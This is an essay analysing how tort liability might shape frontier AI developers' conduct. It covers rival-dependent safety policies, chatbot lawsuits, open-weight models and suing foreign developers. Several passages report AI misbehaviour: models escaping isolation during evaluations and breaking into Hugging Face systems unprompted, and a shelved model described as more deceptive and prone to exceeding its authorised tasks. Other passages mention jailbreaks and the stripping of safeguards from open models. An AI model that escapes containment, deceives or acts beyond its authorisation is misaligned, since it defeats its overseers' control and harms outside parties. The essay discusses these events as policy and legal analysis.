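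Other results from the same industry are mixed. *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, by the same two economists, found that lawsuits over medical devices reduced new products in the affected categories but did not slow firms' patenting, and that firms appeared to develop safer devices in response. Their further study of state laws that limited malpractice liability found that lower liability was associated with less innovation. Crotti (2016), in *Does Tort Reform Actually Stifle Medtech Innovation?*, reports that device patents fell by 14% in states that passed such laws. A Cato Institute research brief suggests this is because doctors who fear lawsuits buy technology that protects them, and want less of it when that risk falls. By analogy, liability might reduce the number of risky AI products while increasing demand for tools that test and monitor them.

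### Moving abroad

Good evidence on relocation comes mostly from environmental regulation, since few studies isolate the effect of tort liability on firms' decisions to leave a country. Rema Hanna's *US Environmental Regulation and FDI* (2010) followed American multinationals from 1966 to 1999. The Clean Air Act imposed stricter rules on polluting plants in counties that failed federal air standards, so some companies faced much more regulation than others in the same industry. The affected companies increased their foreign assets by 5.3% and their foreign output by 9%.

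That is a real but limited shift. Heavily regulated firms did not favour developing countries either, which suggests they were not mainly looking for weak rules. The study also concerns rules that raise costs every day, whereas a company may never have to pay for an unlikely accident. Liability could therefore have a weaker effect on where firms build, unless they expect a judgment large enough to bankrupt them.

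After the Oil Pollution Act, many more companies threatened to leave the American trade than left it. Shell and the French company Elf Aquitaine said they would cut back shipments to the United States, and several tanker owners said they would boycott it. Brooks reports that both oil companies kept chartering ships to American ports. A study for the US Department of Energy found virtually no change in the trading habits of 25 of the best-known independent tanker companies. The American route was the largest in the world, and the extra costs were too small to justify giving it up.

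### What carries over to AI developers

Frontier developers have similar reasons to stay. They need enormous data centres, scarce chips and specialised staff that they could not replace quickly in a country with weaker courts. They also need customers in rich countries. If courts apply the law of the place where the injury happens, a company that trains its models abroad but sells them in California can still be sued there, so moving the laboratory would do little to reduce its liability. Collecting damages from a developer that sells nothing in the United States would be harder.

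AI software is much easier to move than a refinery. A developer can copy a finished model to a server in another country in hours, or license it to a small company that offers it to the public. Most poorly funded start-ups can't afford to train a frontier model, but they can still fine-tune one or turn it into an agent. If liability pushes AI risk towards small firms, as it may have done in the chemical industry, those firms will probably be ones that deploy models.

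Large developers could also put their riskiest products into subsidiaries with few assets. *Bestfoods* suggests that this would make them less careful, though it might protect them less than it protected chemical companies. A parent that trained the model and decided to release it would be a defendant because of its own conduct, not just its subsidiary's. Brooks's example suggests that the effect of higher damages would depend on how often courts held the parent liable. If they usually did, higher damages would give the parent a reason to keep the work under its own control, but if they rarely did, the subsidiary would become more attractive.

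None of these industries offered a winner-take-all prize. A tanker company that delayed a voyage to inspect a ship lost some money but did not risk losing the oil market to whoever sailed first. The vaccine makers left because their profits were small compared with the claims against them. A developer that expects an enormous prize is less likely to quit, but also less likely to accept a delay. The studies are therefore better evidence about where developers would work and how they would organise that work than about how much care they would take.

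The prize could also change which response a developer prefers. Extra testing takes months that a rival can use, while lawyers can set up a subsidiary without delaying a release. A developer in a close race might therefore restructure where an oil company would have inspected its ships. A requirement like the one in Texas would make restructuring harder, because the subsidiary would need insurance before it could operate, but only if an insurer were willing to cover the risk.

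## What AI companies say and do about their rivals

A developer that set up a subsidiary or tested longer because it feared lawsuits would probably not say so. Developers are more open about how they respond to each other. Most leading developers have published rules for handling dangerous models, and some of those rules become less strict when a rival is careless.

### Safety rules that depend on rivals

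OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), revised on April 15, 2025, covers models that could cause severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It lets OpenAI lower its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protection. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the rival. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause.

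According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic had promised since 2023 to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. It replaced that promise on February 24, 2026. The current July 8 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says that if one careful developer paused while others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one could no longer do useful safety research. Anthropic concedes that this had not yet happened. According to PC Gamer, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

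The 2026 change was smaller than it sounds, because it made an existing exception the starting point. A footnote in Anthropic's October 2024 policy already allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent protection, since Anthropic's own addition to the risk would then be small.

| Developer | Policy and date | How rivals affect it |
|---|---|---|
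| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework, April 15, 2025 | OpenAI may lower its safeguards after a rival's careless release, under the conditions above |
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy, July 8, 2026 | Anthropic promises to delay only if it is clearly ahead, or if it falls short of close rivals that all have strong safety measures |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework, February 4, 2025 | Google's use of the measures may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones |
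| Meta | Frontier AI Framework, February 3, 2025 | A danger counts only if people could not already bring it about with existing tools |

Meta's test may give rivals the most influence. Once another company has released a model that can help someone make a weapon, that model is arguably an existing tool, and Meta's own model adds nothing new. OpenAI borrowed the test from Meta but compares its models with the tools available in 2021, so a rival's release cannot make a dangerous capability count as harmless. Rivals matter only at the next step, when OpenAI's safety advisers consider the risk that other companies' models already pose in deciding whether OpenAI's safeguards are good enough.

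Anthropic promises to delay in two cases. If it is clearly ahead, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk. If every close competitor can make such an argument, it will delay until it matches them. In the hardest case, where a rival is close behind and careless, Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing. Most of the game-theory models predict a race in that situation.

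### How the clauses would fare in court

All four policies contain some version of the substitution argument, since each makes a developer's duties depend partly on what others have done or would do. But if OpenAI used its clause, the damages it owed could rise by far more than the total harm would.

Suppose a rival's careless model leads to 100 successful cyberattacks a year, each costing its victim $1 million, and OpenAI relaxes a safeguard in response. Forty of the attackers switch to OpenAI's model, and two attacks succeed that would otherwise have failed. Total harm rises by 2%, and OpenAI might fairly say that this is not a meaningful increase. But 42 victims can now trace their losses to OpenAI's model. If half of them recovered those losses in court, OpenAI would owe $21 million a year for a change that cost the public $2 million. The 40 victims who would have been attacked anyway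 might lose, because the law is unsettled on tools that a criminal could have found elsewhere. But if OpenAI's lawyers expected them to win, the company would have a financial reason not to use the clause that lets it relax safeguards.

Anthropic's reasoning might work better as an argument that a release was reasonable than as one about causation. Ramakrishnan prefers negligence to strict liability partly because negligence takes more account of a risky activity's benefits to outsiders. A developer could argue that staying at the frontier lets it do safety research that protects everyone. A jury might give that some weight in a negligence case, but it would make no difference under strict liability. However, every company in a race can believe this about itself, and a plaintiff could ask why the research required that particular release at that time.

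Written safety promises create legal risk because courts often admit a company's own safety rules as evidence of what reasonable care required, although breaking them is not automatically negligent. Anthropic describes the targets in its new safety roadmaps as public goals and "not hard commitments". It attributes the 2026 rewrite of its safety policy to competition, but softer promises would also give plaintiffs less evidence to use against it.

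### The allegation that OpenAI raced Google

The parents of Adam Raine sued OpenAI in a California state court on August 26, 2025. They allege that its chief executive, Sam Altman, moved the launch of GPT-4o up to May 13, 2024, a day before Google was due to present new versions of Gemini, and that this compressed months of planned safety testing into one week. In its formal answer that November, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused Adam's death. It blamed misuse of the product and said ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

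The case is still pending. Ramakrishnan places it in the first major batch of tort suits over general-purpose models, along with *Shamblin v. OpenAI*. Another family filed that suit in November 2025, and it also alleges a rush to beat Google.

The claim about testing has some independent support. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI employees had felt pressure to finish their tests within a week, and that the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. OpenAI said it had not cut corners, though it acknowledged the launch had been stressful. The claim about motive is weaker, because the public evidence for it is largely that the two launches were a day apart. Only OpenAI's internal messages or sworn testimony could show why Altman chose the date.

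The hurried tests may also have been the wrong ones for this lawsuit. The Post described a procedure meant to prevent catastrophic harm, which is a very different concern from how a chatbot treats a distressed teenager. That makes it hard to rely on Judge Calabresi's reasoning in the overdose case. On the day the family sued, OpenAI published an acknowledgment that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. The family could make a better argument from this, that proper tests of long conversations would have exposed the fault.

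Evidence of racing is particularly useful for winning punitive damages. In California, a plaintiff must show by clear and convincing evidence that the defendant acted with malice, oppression or fraud, and malice includes a conscious disregard for other people's safety. If the defendant is a company, the plaintiff must also connect the conduct to an officer, director or managing agent. Senior executives usually decide whether to move a major launch. If they had discussed what the tests might find, a jury could conclude that they knew the risks.

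In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981), a California appeals court upheld $3.5 million in punitive damages over a fire in a Ford Pinto, after the trial judge had reduced the jury's award from $125 million. The court called the Pinto a "rush project" in which styling came before engineering. There was also evidence that Ford's managers knew the fuel tank was vulnerable and that a fix would cost only a few dollars per car. The rush alone would probably not have justified punitive damages, and an AI developer that hurried but honestly thought its model was safe would have a fair defence against them.

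The US Supreme Court has limited punitive damages as well, saying that few awards of ten or more times the compensation will be constitutional. If a family won $10 million in compensation and nine times as much in punitive damages, the developer would owe $100 million, or about 0.03% of the $300 billion at which investors valued OpenAI in 2025. One such verdict would not outweigh a large prize, but a hundred of them, totaling $10 billion, might.

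### Changes after the chatbot suits

OpenAI said on the day of the Raine suit that it would introduce parental controls, and it did so about a month later. Character.AI, which lets people talk to invented characters, took longer to act but made a larger concession. Megan Garcia had sued it and Google after her 14-year-old son died in February 2024. AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025) reports that a federal judge allowed her claims, which included negligence and product liability, to go ahead. In October 2025, about five months after that ruling, Character.AI announced that users under 18 could no longer hold open-ended conversations with its characters. Character.AI and Google agreed to settle Garcia's case and four others in January 2026.

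Liability is a plausible explanation, because both companies changed the features the families had complained about. But they also faced other pressures in the same months. The Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into companion chatbots in September 2025, and California passed a law on them in October. Meta, which was not a defendant in the Raine or Garcia suits, also restricted its chatbots' conversations with teenagers that August, after a Reuters investigation and questions from senators. Bad publicity and the threat of regulation seem to have been enough to make Meta act, and they may have been enough for the other two companies.

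None of these changes set the companies back much in the race for more capable models. OpenAI could add parental controls without delaying its next release, and Character.AI was not competing to build the most capable model. In the earlier formula, the companies bore the direct cost of the precaution, c, while their chance of winning the prize hardly changed. It would be harder for liability to make a company delay a frontier model, because the delay could reduce that chance.

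### OpenAI's pauses and the shelved model

In the summer of 2026, during internal cybersecurity evaluations, OpenAI's models got around the controls meant to isolate them and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* acknowledges that nobody had told the models to target Hugging Face. That summer, OpenAI also found that Astra, its next major model, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability. OpenAI's rules require it to halt development at that level until it has specified adequate safeguards.

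*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company paused about two weeks of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and put its largest training run on hold. It also made a new monitoring system compulsory for its most capable training runs, which adds roughly 20% to the computing power those runs need. If computing power is the bottleneck, a ten-week run now takes twelve weeks, and a rival without such monitoring gains two weeks. OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped, because it had underestimated what the model could do.

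The delay was short. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, dated September 1, confirmed the Critical rating and set out stronger safeguards. Astra was on sale by September 11, and *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported that demand for it had led OpenAI to stop accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. OpenAI's written rules probably contributed to the pause, since they specified what to do at the Critical level. But OpenAI had announced in August that it was rewriting those rules, and it could loosen them.

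Reuters reported on September 28, 2026, that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

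OpenAI gave up a launch date while its rivals were free to carry on, and said its internal standards were the reason. Liability would also have been a reason, because an agent that exceeds its instructions can damage a customer's systems. Sales would have been another, since businesses have little use for such an agent.

There is more direct evidence for reputation. Siddiqui links OpenAI's new caution to resignations, public warnings from former researchers and the security disclosures. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026), Altman said that focusing on safety would have a downside but was worth it to maintain confidence that US companies were developing AI responsibly. In Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026), he said the company must set its pace based on safety, not business pressure.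 An executive would have reason to say this whatever the company's motives, so the shelved release is better evidence than the interviews.

A model that customers want but that endangers outsiders would be a better test of these explanations, because sales would give the company a reason to release it and liability a reason to delay. The original Astra came closer to this case because of its hacking ability, and OpenAI released it with added safeguards after a delay of weeks.

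### Anthropic's threshold and its share sale

Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026. A company that misleads investors in such a filing can owe them damages, so it has more reason to be careful there than in a blog post. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a November 10 amendment to the filing in which Anthropic said it had met its threshold for AI-assisted research, roughly the point at which AI doubles the speed of AI progress. It based this on its overall rate of progress and the models it expected to build. A day earlier, it had written that its newest released model did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain.

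This threshold is meant to define the "highly capable" models covered by Anthropic's promises about competitors. If such a model is imminent, whether the company must delay depends mostly on its rivals. It would have to wait for a strong safety argument if it had a clear lead, but neither promise would bind it if a careless rival were close.

On November 30, Anthropic stopped the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The company's policy has stated since April that it may pause even when its promises about competitors do not apply. The pause is some evidence against the substitution argument, although chief executive Dario Amodei announced it in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay that also calls for legislation.

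Pausing general release protects customers and the likely victims of misuse, but the developer can still train new models and use them for its own research. Ramakrishnan lists this internal use among the activities that products liability does not cover well. A developer that feared lawsuits could therefore hold back its products and stay in the race. The Hugging Face break-in shows that a model can harm outsiders before anyone sells it.

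The filing also indicates the commercial pressure on Anthropic. Fortune reported in November that the company had quarterly revenue of $17 billion and about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. At that rate, the commitments equal about 13 years of revenue. A company with such obligations could suffer badly if it fell behind. People harmed by its AI could suffer too, because in a bankruptcy they would usually have to share what was left with suppliers and other unsecured creditors.

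### The White House Accord

Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026: Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. According to Gan, they committed to four layers of safety controls and audits. The accord is voluntary, sets no penalties and does not limit how fast anyone develops AI.

Reuters reported on December 3 that the six companies had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors.

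The accord may still affect what happens in court. If a developer released a model after an auditor had warned it about a fault, the warning would help a plaintiff prove that the company knew. An auditor's approval would help the company show that it had taken care. Audits could also weaken the incentive that liability gives developers not to investigate their own risks, since a company that refused a test its rivals had accepted would look bad to a jury. But the companies hire the auditors, and a developer might prefer one that asked few questions and still gave it an approval to show in court.

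OpenAI and Anthropic both say they want rules on speed as well. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, OpenAI called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each successive threshold, but OpenAI has not said where the first one should be. OpenAI argued that a developer holding back alone can lose ground, and said its own pause hurt its competitive position. Anthropic plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of research by January 15, 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

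A company might make these proposals because it would slow down if others did, as players do in a trust dilemma, or because it wants credit for caution while it waits for rules that may never come. One way to tell would be to see whether the companies accept a rule with penalties once somebody drafts one. OpenAI's policy paper calls for government measures that "shift incentives", and a liability rule covering all six signatories would be one. But no Chinese developer signed the accord, so any of the six could still point to a rival outside it.

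## Open-weight and foreign developers: what can be traced and who can be made to pay

The Chinese developers missing from the White House Accord are only months behind the American leaders, and several of them let anyone download their models. The strongest open-weight model in early December 2026 was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures a model's lag from the first day on which a publicly available closed model had reached the same score on a common index. On December 3, Kimi was 93 days behind by this measure, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177.

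Kimi was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4, but the lag grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at its release in 2024, so a short gap is not new. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, which would make the real gap longer.

Open models are further behind at hacking. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for the research group Epoch AI, reports that the best of them, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scores where closed models did six to seven months earlier. The UK's AI Security Institute tested two slightly older open models and, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, puts them four to seven months behind. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025.

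The trend is less clear for general ability. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average lag of about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. The measured lag also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones, perhaps because developers can tune their models to questions they have seen.

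### How much time restraint buys

A US company that holds back a dangerous capability therefore protects the public for months rather than years. Suppose a closed model that can break into hospital networks is ready in January, and an equally capable open-weight model will appear in July regardless. Delaying the closed model until April keeps the capability from criminals for three months. Delaying it past July gives no further protection, because criminals can then download the open-weight model. But if the open-weight developer learns from the closed model, for instance by training on its answers, delaying the closed model also delays the open-weight one.

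Restricting access to a model can give defenders a useful head start, even if it lasts only a few months. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its hacking-capable model Claude Mythos Preview only to trusted defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. A comparable open model arrived about five months later, according to Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*. The defenders therefore had fixes to work on before attackers had such a tool. Uren (2026), who argued in June in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that open models were making such restrictions pointless, was right only that the restriction could not last. As the gap in hacking ability between open and closed models shrinks, defenders have less time to prepare, the UK institute warns in The Decoder's *Open weight models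 now match frontier cyber performance*.

The gap also affects when a developer can plausibly use the substitution argument in a lawsuit. A developer that releases a new hacking capability six months before any open model has it cannot plausibly claim that the attacker would have found the same help in a free download. That claim becomes plausible once an equivalent open model is available, although courts have not settled whether it is a defence. Liability should therefore be strongest in the first months after a capability appears, which is also when developers benefit most from being first.

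### Why published models are harder to trace

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can log requests, notice suspicious patterns and cut off a user. Ramakrishnan explains that it gives up all of this by posting the weights, and cannot reverse the decision. If it later discovers that the model encourages suicidal users, it can do nothing about the copies people have already downloaded. If ransomware shuts down a clinic, the developer has no logs to give investigators, and the only record of the requests that produced the code may be on the criminal's own computer.

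Anyone with modest technical skill can also retrain the model to remove its safeguards, though often they don't need to. Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques that failed against Claude. They work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM's developer, Z.ai, but an outside test of the previous version also found weak safeguards. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking and biology tasks with dangerous uses that the non-profit SaferAI gave it.

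A developer can argue that whoever altered its model is to blame. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), a moulding machine crushed a worker's hand after his employer had cut a hole in its safety gate. New York's highest court refused to hold the manufacturer liable for the design, despite evidence that the company knew how the employer used the machine. In *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998), a teenager lost his hand in a meat grinder whose guard someone had removed. The same court held that even when an alteration shields a manufacturer from liability for the design, the manufacturer can still be liable for failing to warn users. An open-weight developer can add a warning at almost no cost, but a warning will not stop a criminal. Courts in many other states consider whether the alteration was foreseeable, which should help victims, since people routinely strip the safeguards from open models.

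Licences give developers less protection than their wording suggests. Moonshot AI's *Modified MIT License* (2025), which covered an earlier Kimi model, supplies the software "as is" and disclaims liability. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* explains that such disclaimers are standard in software and that customers have little power to negotiate them. But a commenter on that essay pointed out that a disclaimer cannot settle what a careless developer owes an injured stranger, because the two have no contract. The licence might therefore protect Moonshot against claims from a company that downloaded the model, but it should not protect Moonshot against claims from the clinic.

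The number of people involved may be a bigger obstacle than the licence. One person might retrain the model, another might compress it to run on cheaper hardware, and a third might build it into a hacking tool and sell it to the attacker. Each could blame the others, and the clinic would have to work out what each one contributed.

### How the law can favour the riskier release

Ramakrishnan argues that requiring victims to prove causation can reward developers for choosing the riskier way to release a model, because a developer owes less when victims cannot link their injuries to its model.

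Here is an example with invented figures. A hosted model leads to 10 successful attacks a year, each costing $10 million, and victims can trace 90% of them. If the developer publishes the weights instead, there are 40 attacks a year, but victims can trace only 15%.

| | Hosted model | Published weights |
|---|---|---|
| Total harm | $100 million | $400 million |
| Damages under strict liability | $90 million | $60 million |
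| Damages under negligence, if only publishing was careless | $0 | $60 million |

Under strict liability, publishing saves the developer $30 million a year in damages and costs the public an extra $300 million. Publishing remains cheaper for the developer unless victims can trace at least 22.5% of the attacks.

Ramakrishnan thinks negligence partly offsets this, and the last row of the table illustrates how it can. A jury can treat the decision to publish as the careless act, while a developer that hosts its model with reasonable care owes nothing. Negligence can also cover weights that a developer gives away, which products liability may not reach because it generally requires a commercial sale or distribution. The offset is only partial because $60 million is still a small part of the $400 million in harm. And if a jury finds that publishing was reasonable, the developer owes nothing for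 either kind of release.

### What victims can use against an open developer

Developers that publish weights can still be identified. Moonshot, for example, releases its models under its own name. Published weights can also be evidence. If the police seize an attacker's computer, investigators can compare the model on it with the public version. The victim's experts can also test that exact model, whereas a closed developer may have withdrawn the version that did the damage. Licence terms can also make it easier to tell which model a large business uses. The licence for Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2, quoted in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (Willison, 2026), requires any product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to display the model's name.

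An open developer that now publishes a model of similar ability to GLM-5.3 without safeguards would also struggle to claim that misuse took it by surprise. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks for about $1,000 each. Browser makers often publish the code for a fix before users receive the update, so such an attack could work on users who are still waiting for it.

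In a negligence case, a court would weigh that danger against the substantial benefits of openness. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a New Zealand broadcaster building speech models for the Māori language and East African farmers diagnosing diseased cassava leaves on phones with no signal. Ramakrishnan adds that open weights let independent researchers do safety work that closed access makes difficult. A court is therefore unlikely to treat every open release as careless. It could more easily find fault with a developer that skipped a precaution its competitors had shown to be practical.

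Moonshot may have supplied such a precaution. Before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro, it removed hacking material from the model's training, saying it did not want to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the released model solved 81.0% of the tasks on the company's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without the cuts.

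The cuts doubled Kimi K3.1 Pro's failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but a model that solves 81% of hacking tasks is still very capable. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the previous Kimi model solved only 33.3%, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement. The cuts also put Kimi behind a rival open model from DeepSeek, which solved 85.7% and which Kimi would otherwise have beaten. A criminal who wants the more capable model can use DeepSeek's, so the cuts reduce Moonshot's contribution to the harm by more than they reduce the harm itself.

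The precaution seems to have reduced the model's ordinary usefulness very little. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, the model scored 65.7% on a test of coding agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%. This result would help a plaintiff suing another open-weight developer, because claims of defective design often depend on whether the defendant could have chosen a safer design at reasonable cost. Filtering is also harder to undo than a trained refusal once the model has been downloaded, since an attacker has to teach the model what it never learned instead of just removing a restriction.

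### The European exemption

American courts have not settled whether software is a product, but the European Union's new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI systems, as one and makes manufacturers strictly liable for harm from defects. The directive applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026.

The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside commercial activity. According to its recitals, the explanatory notes that precede the rules, uploading software to a public repository is not commercial in itself. Charging for the software ends the exemption. So does requiring users' personal data in return, unless the supplier uses the data only to improve the software's security, compatibility or interoperability.

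A university that posts a model for anyone to use should be exempt. Moonshot's position is less certain because it gives away the weights but sells access to the same model, and free supply can count as commercial under the directive. A court might decide that the free release advertises the paid service, or treat the two as separate.

Kimi might also fail to qualify as open-source software, which the recitals describe as software whose source code is openly shared and which people can freely use, modify and redistribute. Mozilla checked sixteen notable open releases, and none included the training data information required by the usual definition of open-source AI. A licence with special terms for large businesses also fits the recitals' description poorly. The directive does not mention weights, so judges will have to decide how much a developer must share to qualify for the exemption.

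The exemption protects the author of a free model, but not a company that builds the model into something it sells. If a firm puts an exempt model into a medical app and a defect in the model injures a patient, the firm is liable. A company that substantially modifies a product and puts it back on the market also counts as its manufacturer. When the original manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can claim from the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative. This works well for physical goods such as toasters, but a person who downloads a model from a foreign website may have neither an importer nor a representative to sue.

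The directive also stops manufacturers from using a contract to exclude their liability to an injured person. A court can presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant has shown that the defect or link is likely. But only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to private property or the loss of personal data files, so the clinic could not recover its ransomware losses. An attacker's successful use of a model also may not mean that the model was defective. The United States has no general exemption like the directive's, though the Future of Life Institute's model bill includes a clause on open-weight models.

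### Suing a developer in China

If the clinic is in Texas and can prove that a Chinese developer's model wrote the ransomware, it still needs a court with jurisdiction over the developer, a valid way to serve the developer with the lawsuit, and assets it can collect.

An American court normally has power over a foreign company only if the company deliberately did business in the state and the claim relates to that business. In *J. McIntyre Machinery v. Nicastro* (2011), the Supreme Court ruled that a worker injured in New Jersey by a machine made in England could not sue the manufacturer there, because it had marketed its machines to the United States as a whole without targeting New Jersey. A foreign developer that only posts weights for the whole world could make the same argument. For claims under federal law, federal courts can consider a foreign company's dealings with the entire country,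 but most tort claims arise under state law.

The clinic's chances improve if the developer also sells access to its model in Texas. In *Ford v. Montana Eighth Judicial District Court* (2021), a driver died in Montana in a car that Ford had sold in another state. The Supreme Court let the case go ahead in Montana because Ford advertised, sold and repaired the same model there. By analogy, selling access to Kimi in Texas might let a Texas court hear a claim about a downloaded copy.

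Delivering the lawsuit is slow but usually possible. China belongs to the Hague Service Convention, a treaty on sending legal papers abroad, but does not accept them by post. The papers must go through its Ministry of Justice, which can take a year or more. If the developer has an American subsidiary that counts as its agent, the clinic can serve the papers there and avoid the treaty.

Collecting the money is harder. The United States and China have no treaty on enforcing each other's court judgments. Chinese courts have enforced some American judgments since 2017, but they can refuse to enforce punitive damages that far exceed the actual loss. Weil's plan to award punitive damages after near misses would therefore do little to deter a developer whose assets are all in China. Chinese law also forbids companies from giving foreign courts data stored in China without official permission, so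 internal safety records might never reach the jury.

### Drywall and masks

Two sets of lawsuits show how much the outcome depends on what a defendant has to lose in the United States. A building boom and the hurricanes of 2005 left American builders short of drywall, so they imported large amounts from China. Some of it gave off sulphur gases that corroded wiring and air conditioners. Thousands of homeowners sued, and Judge Eldon Fallon took charge of the federal cases in New Orleans in 2009. The German Knauf group, whose Chinese subsidiary had made some of the drywall, agreed in 2011 to pay for repairs.

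Taishan Gypsum, a Chinese manufacturer with state-owned parents, ignored the first suit, so in 2010 Fallon entered a default judgment against it of $2.6 million for seven Virginia families. Taishan then contested the court's jurisdiction but lost on appeal in 2014 and stopped taking part again. When it missed a hearing about its assets that July, Fallon held it in contempt and fined it $40,000. He also barred Taishan and its affiliates from doing business in the United States until it rejoined the case, and set the penalty for disobeying at a quarter of that year's profits.

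Taishan returned to court in early 2015 and paid the families. In 2019 it agreed to pay $248 million to settle most of the remaining federal claims. The ban probably did more than the fine to bring Taishan back, because it threatened sales by related companies that may have had nothing to do with drywall. But the ban alone was not enough to produce the settlement, which took four more years of litigation. One state-owned parent escaped the litigation in 2016 because American law gives foreign governments and many of their companies immunity from suit.

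A start-up that discounts future costs by 30% a year would treat a $248 million payment due in ten years as a cost of about $18 million today. It would also have won or lost the race by the time it had to pay.

Missouri sued the Chinese government, the Communist Party and several other Chinese bodies in April 2020 over the Covid-19 pandemic. A federal judge dismissed the whole case because of foreign state immunity. In 2024 an appeals court revived one claim, that China had hoarded masks and other protective equipment, because immunity does not cover commercial activity with a direct effect in the United States. None of the defendants appeared in court. In March 2025 the judge awarded Missouri about $24.5 billion, roughly three times the loss he found the state had suffered.

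The Chinese government rejects the judgment, and Missouri has no easy way to collect it. The state's attorney general promised to seize Chinese-owned property, including farmland, but American law protects most foreign government property from seizure, and a plaintiff usually cannot take a Chinese company's assets to pay the government's debt. The drywall cases are a better guide for AI because a private developer such as Moonshot could not claim state immunity. The victims in those cases also collected far more money than Missouri has, although their claim was much smaller.

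A foreign developer has a financial reason to pay a judgment only up to the value of its American assets plus whatever it would lose by leaving the American market. If the assets are worth $50 million and the market $200 million, a $1 billion judgment deters it no more than a $250 million one. Insolvency sets a similar limit for a small American company. Unlike a developer that sells subscriptions to Americans, one that only posts weights would have no American revenue to lose, and even a ban like Fallon's could not recall the copies already in use.

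### Hosts and deployers

Victims who cannot collect from the developer can try to collect from a company in their own country that supplied the product. The drywall homeowners pursued Banner Supply, a Florida distributor, which agreed along with its insurers to pay about $55 million. For AI, the closest equivalents are the companies that run open models for other people and the businesses that build them into products.

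The American company Databricks, for example, offers Moonshot's models directly to its customers and makes those customers responsible for following the terms of use. Those terms can divide a loss between Databricks and a hospital that rents a model, but they do not bind the hospital's patients.

A host can keep logs, filter requests and close accounts, powers the original developer gave up by publishing the weights. If the host were liable for harm it could have prevented, it would also have a reason to offer safer models. Suppose an unsafe model exposed it to $20 million a year in expected damages and a safer one to $5 million. The host would spend up to $15 million a year on filters for the unsafe model, or would switch to the safer one. A foreign developer that wanted American hosts to carry its models would then have some incentive to make them safer, even if no court could reach it.

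In Texas, a seller is normally not liable for a defective product that someone else made, but it loses that protection if the manufacturer is insolvent or outside the court's jurisdiction. This exception covers a host only if a hosted model is a product and running it for customers counts as selling it, and the law is unclear on both points.

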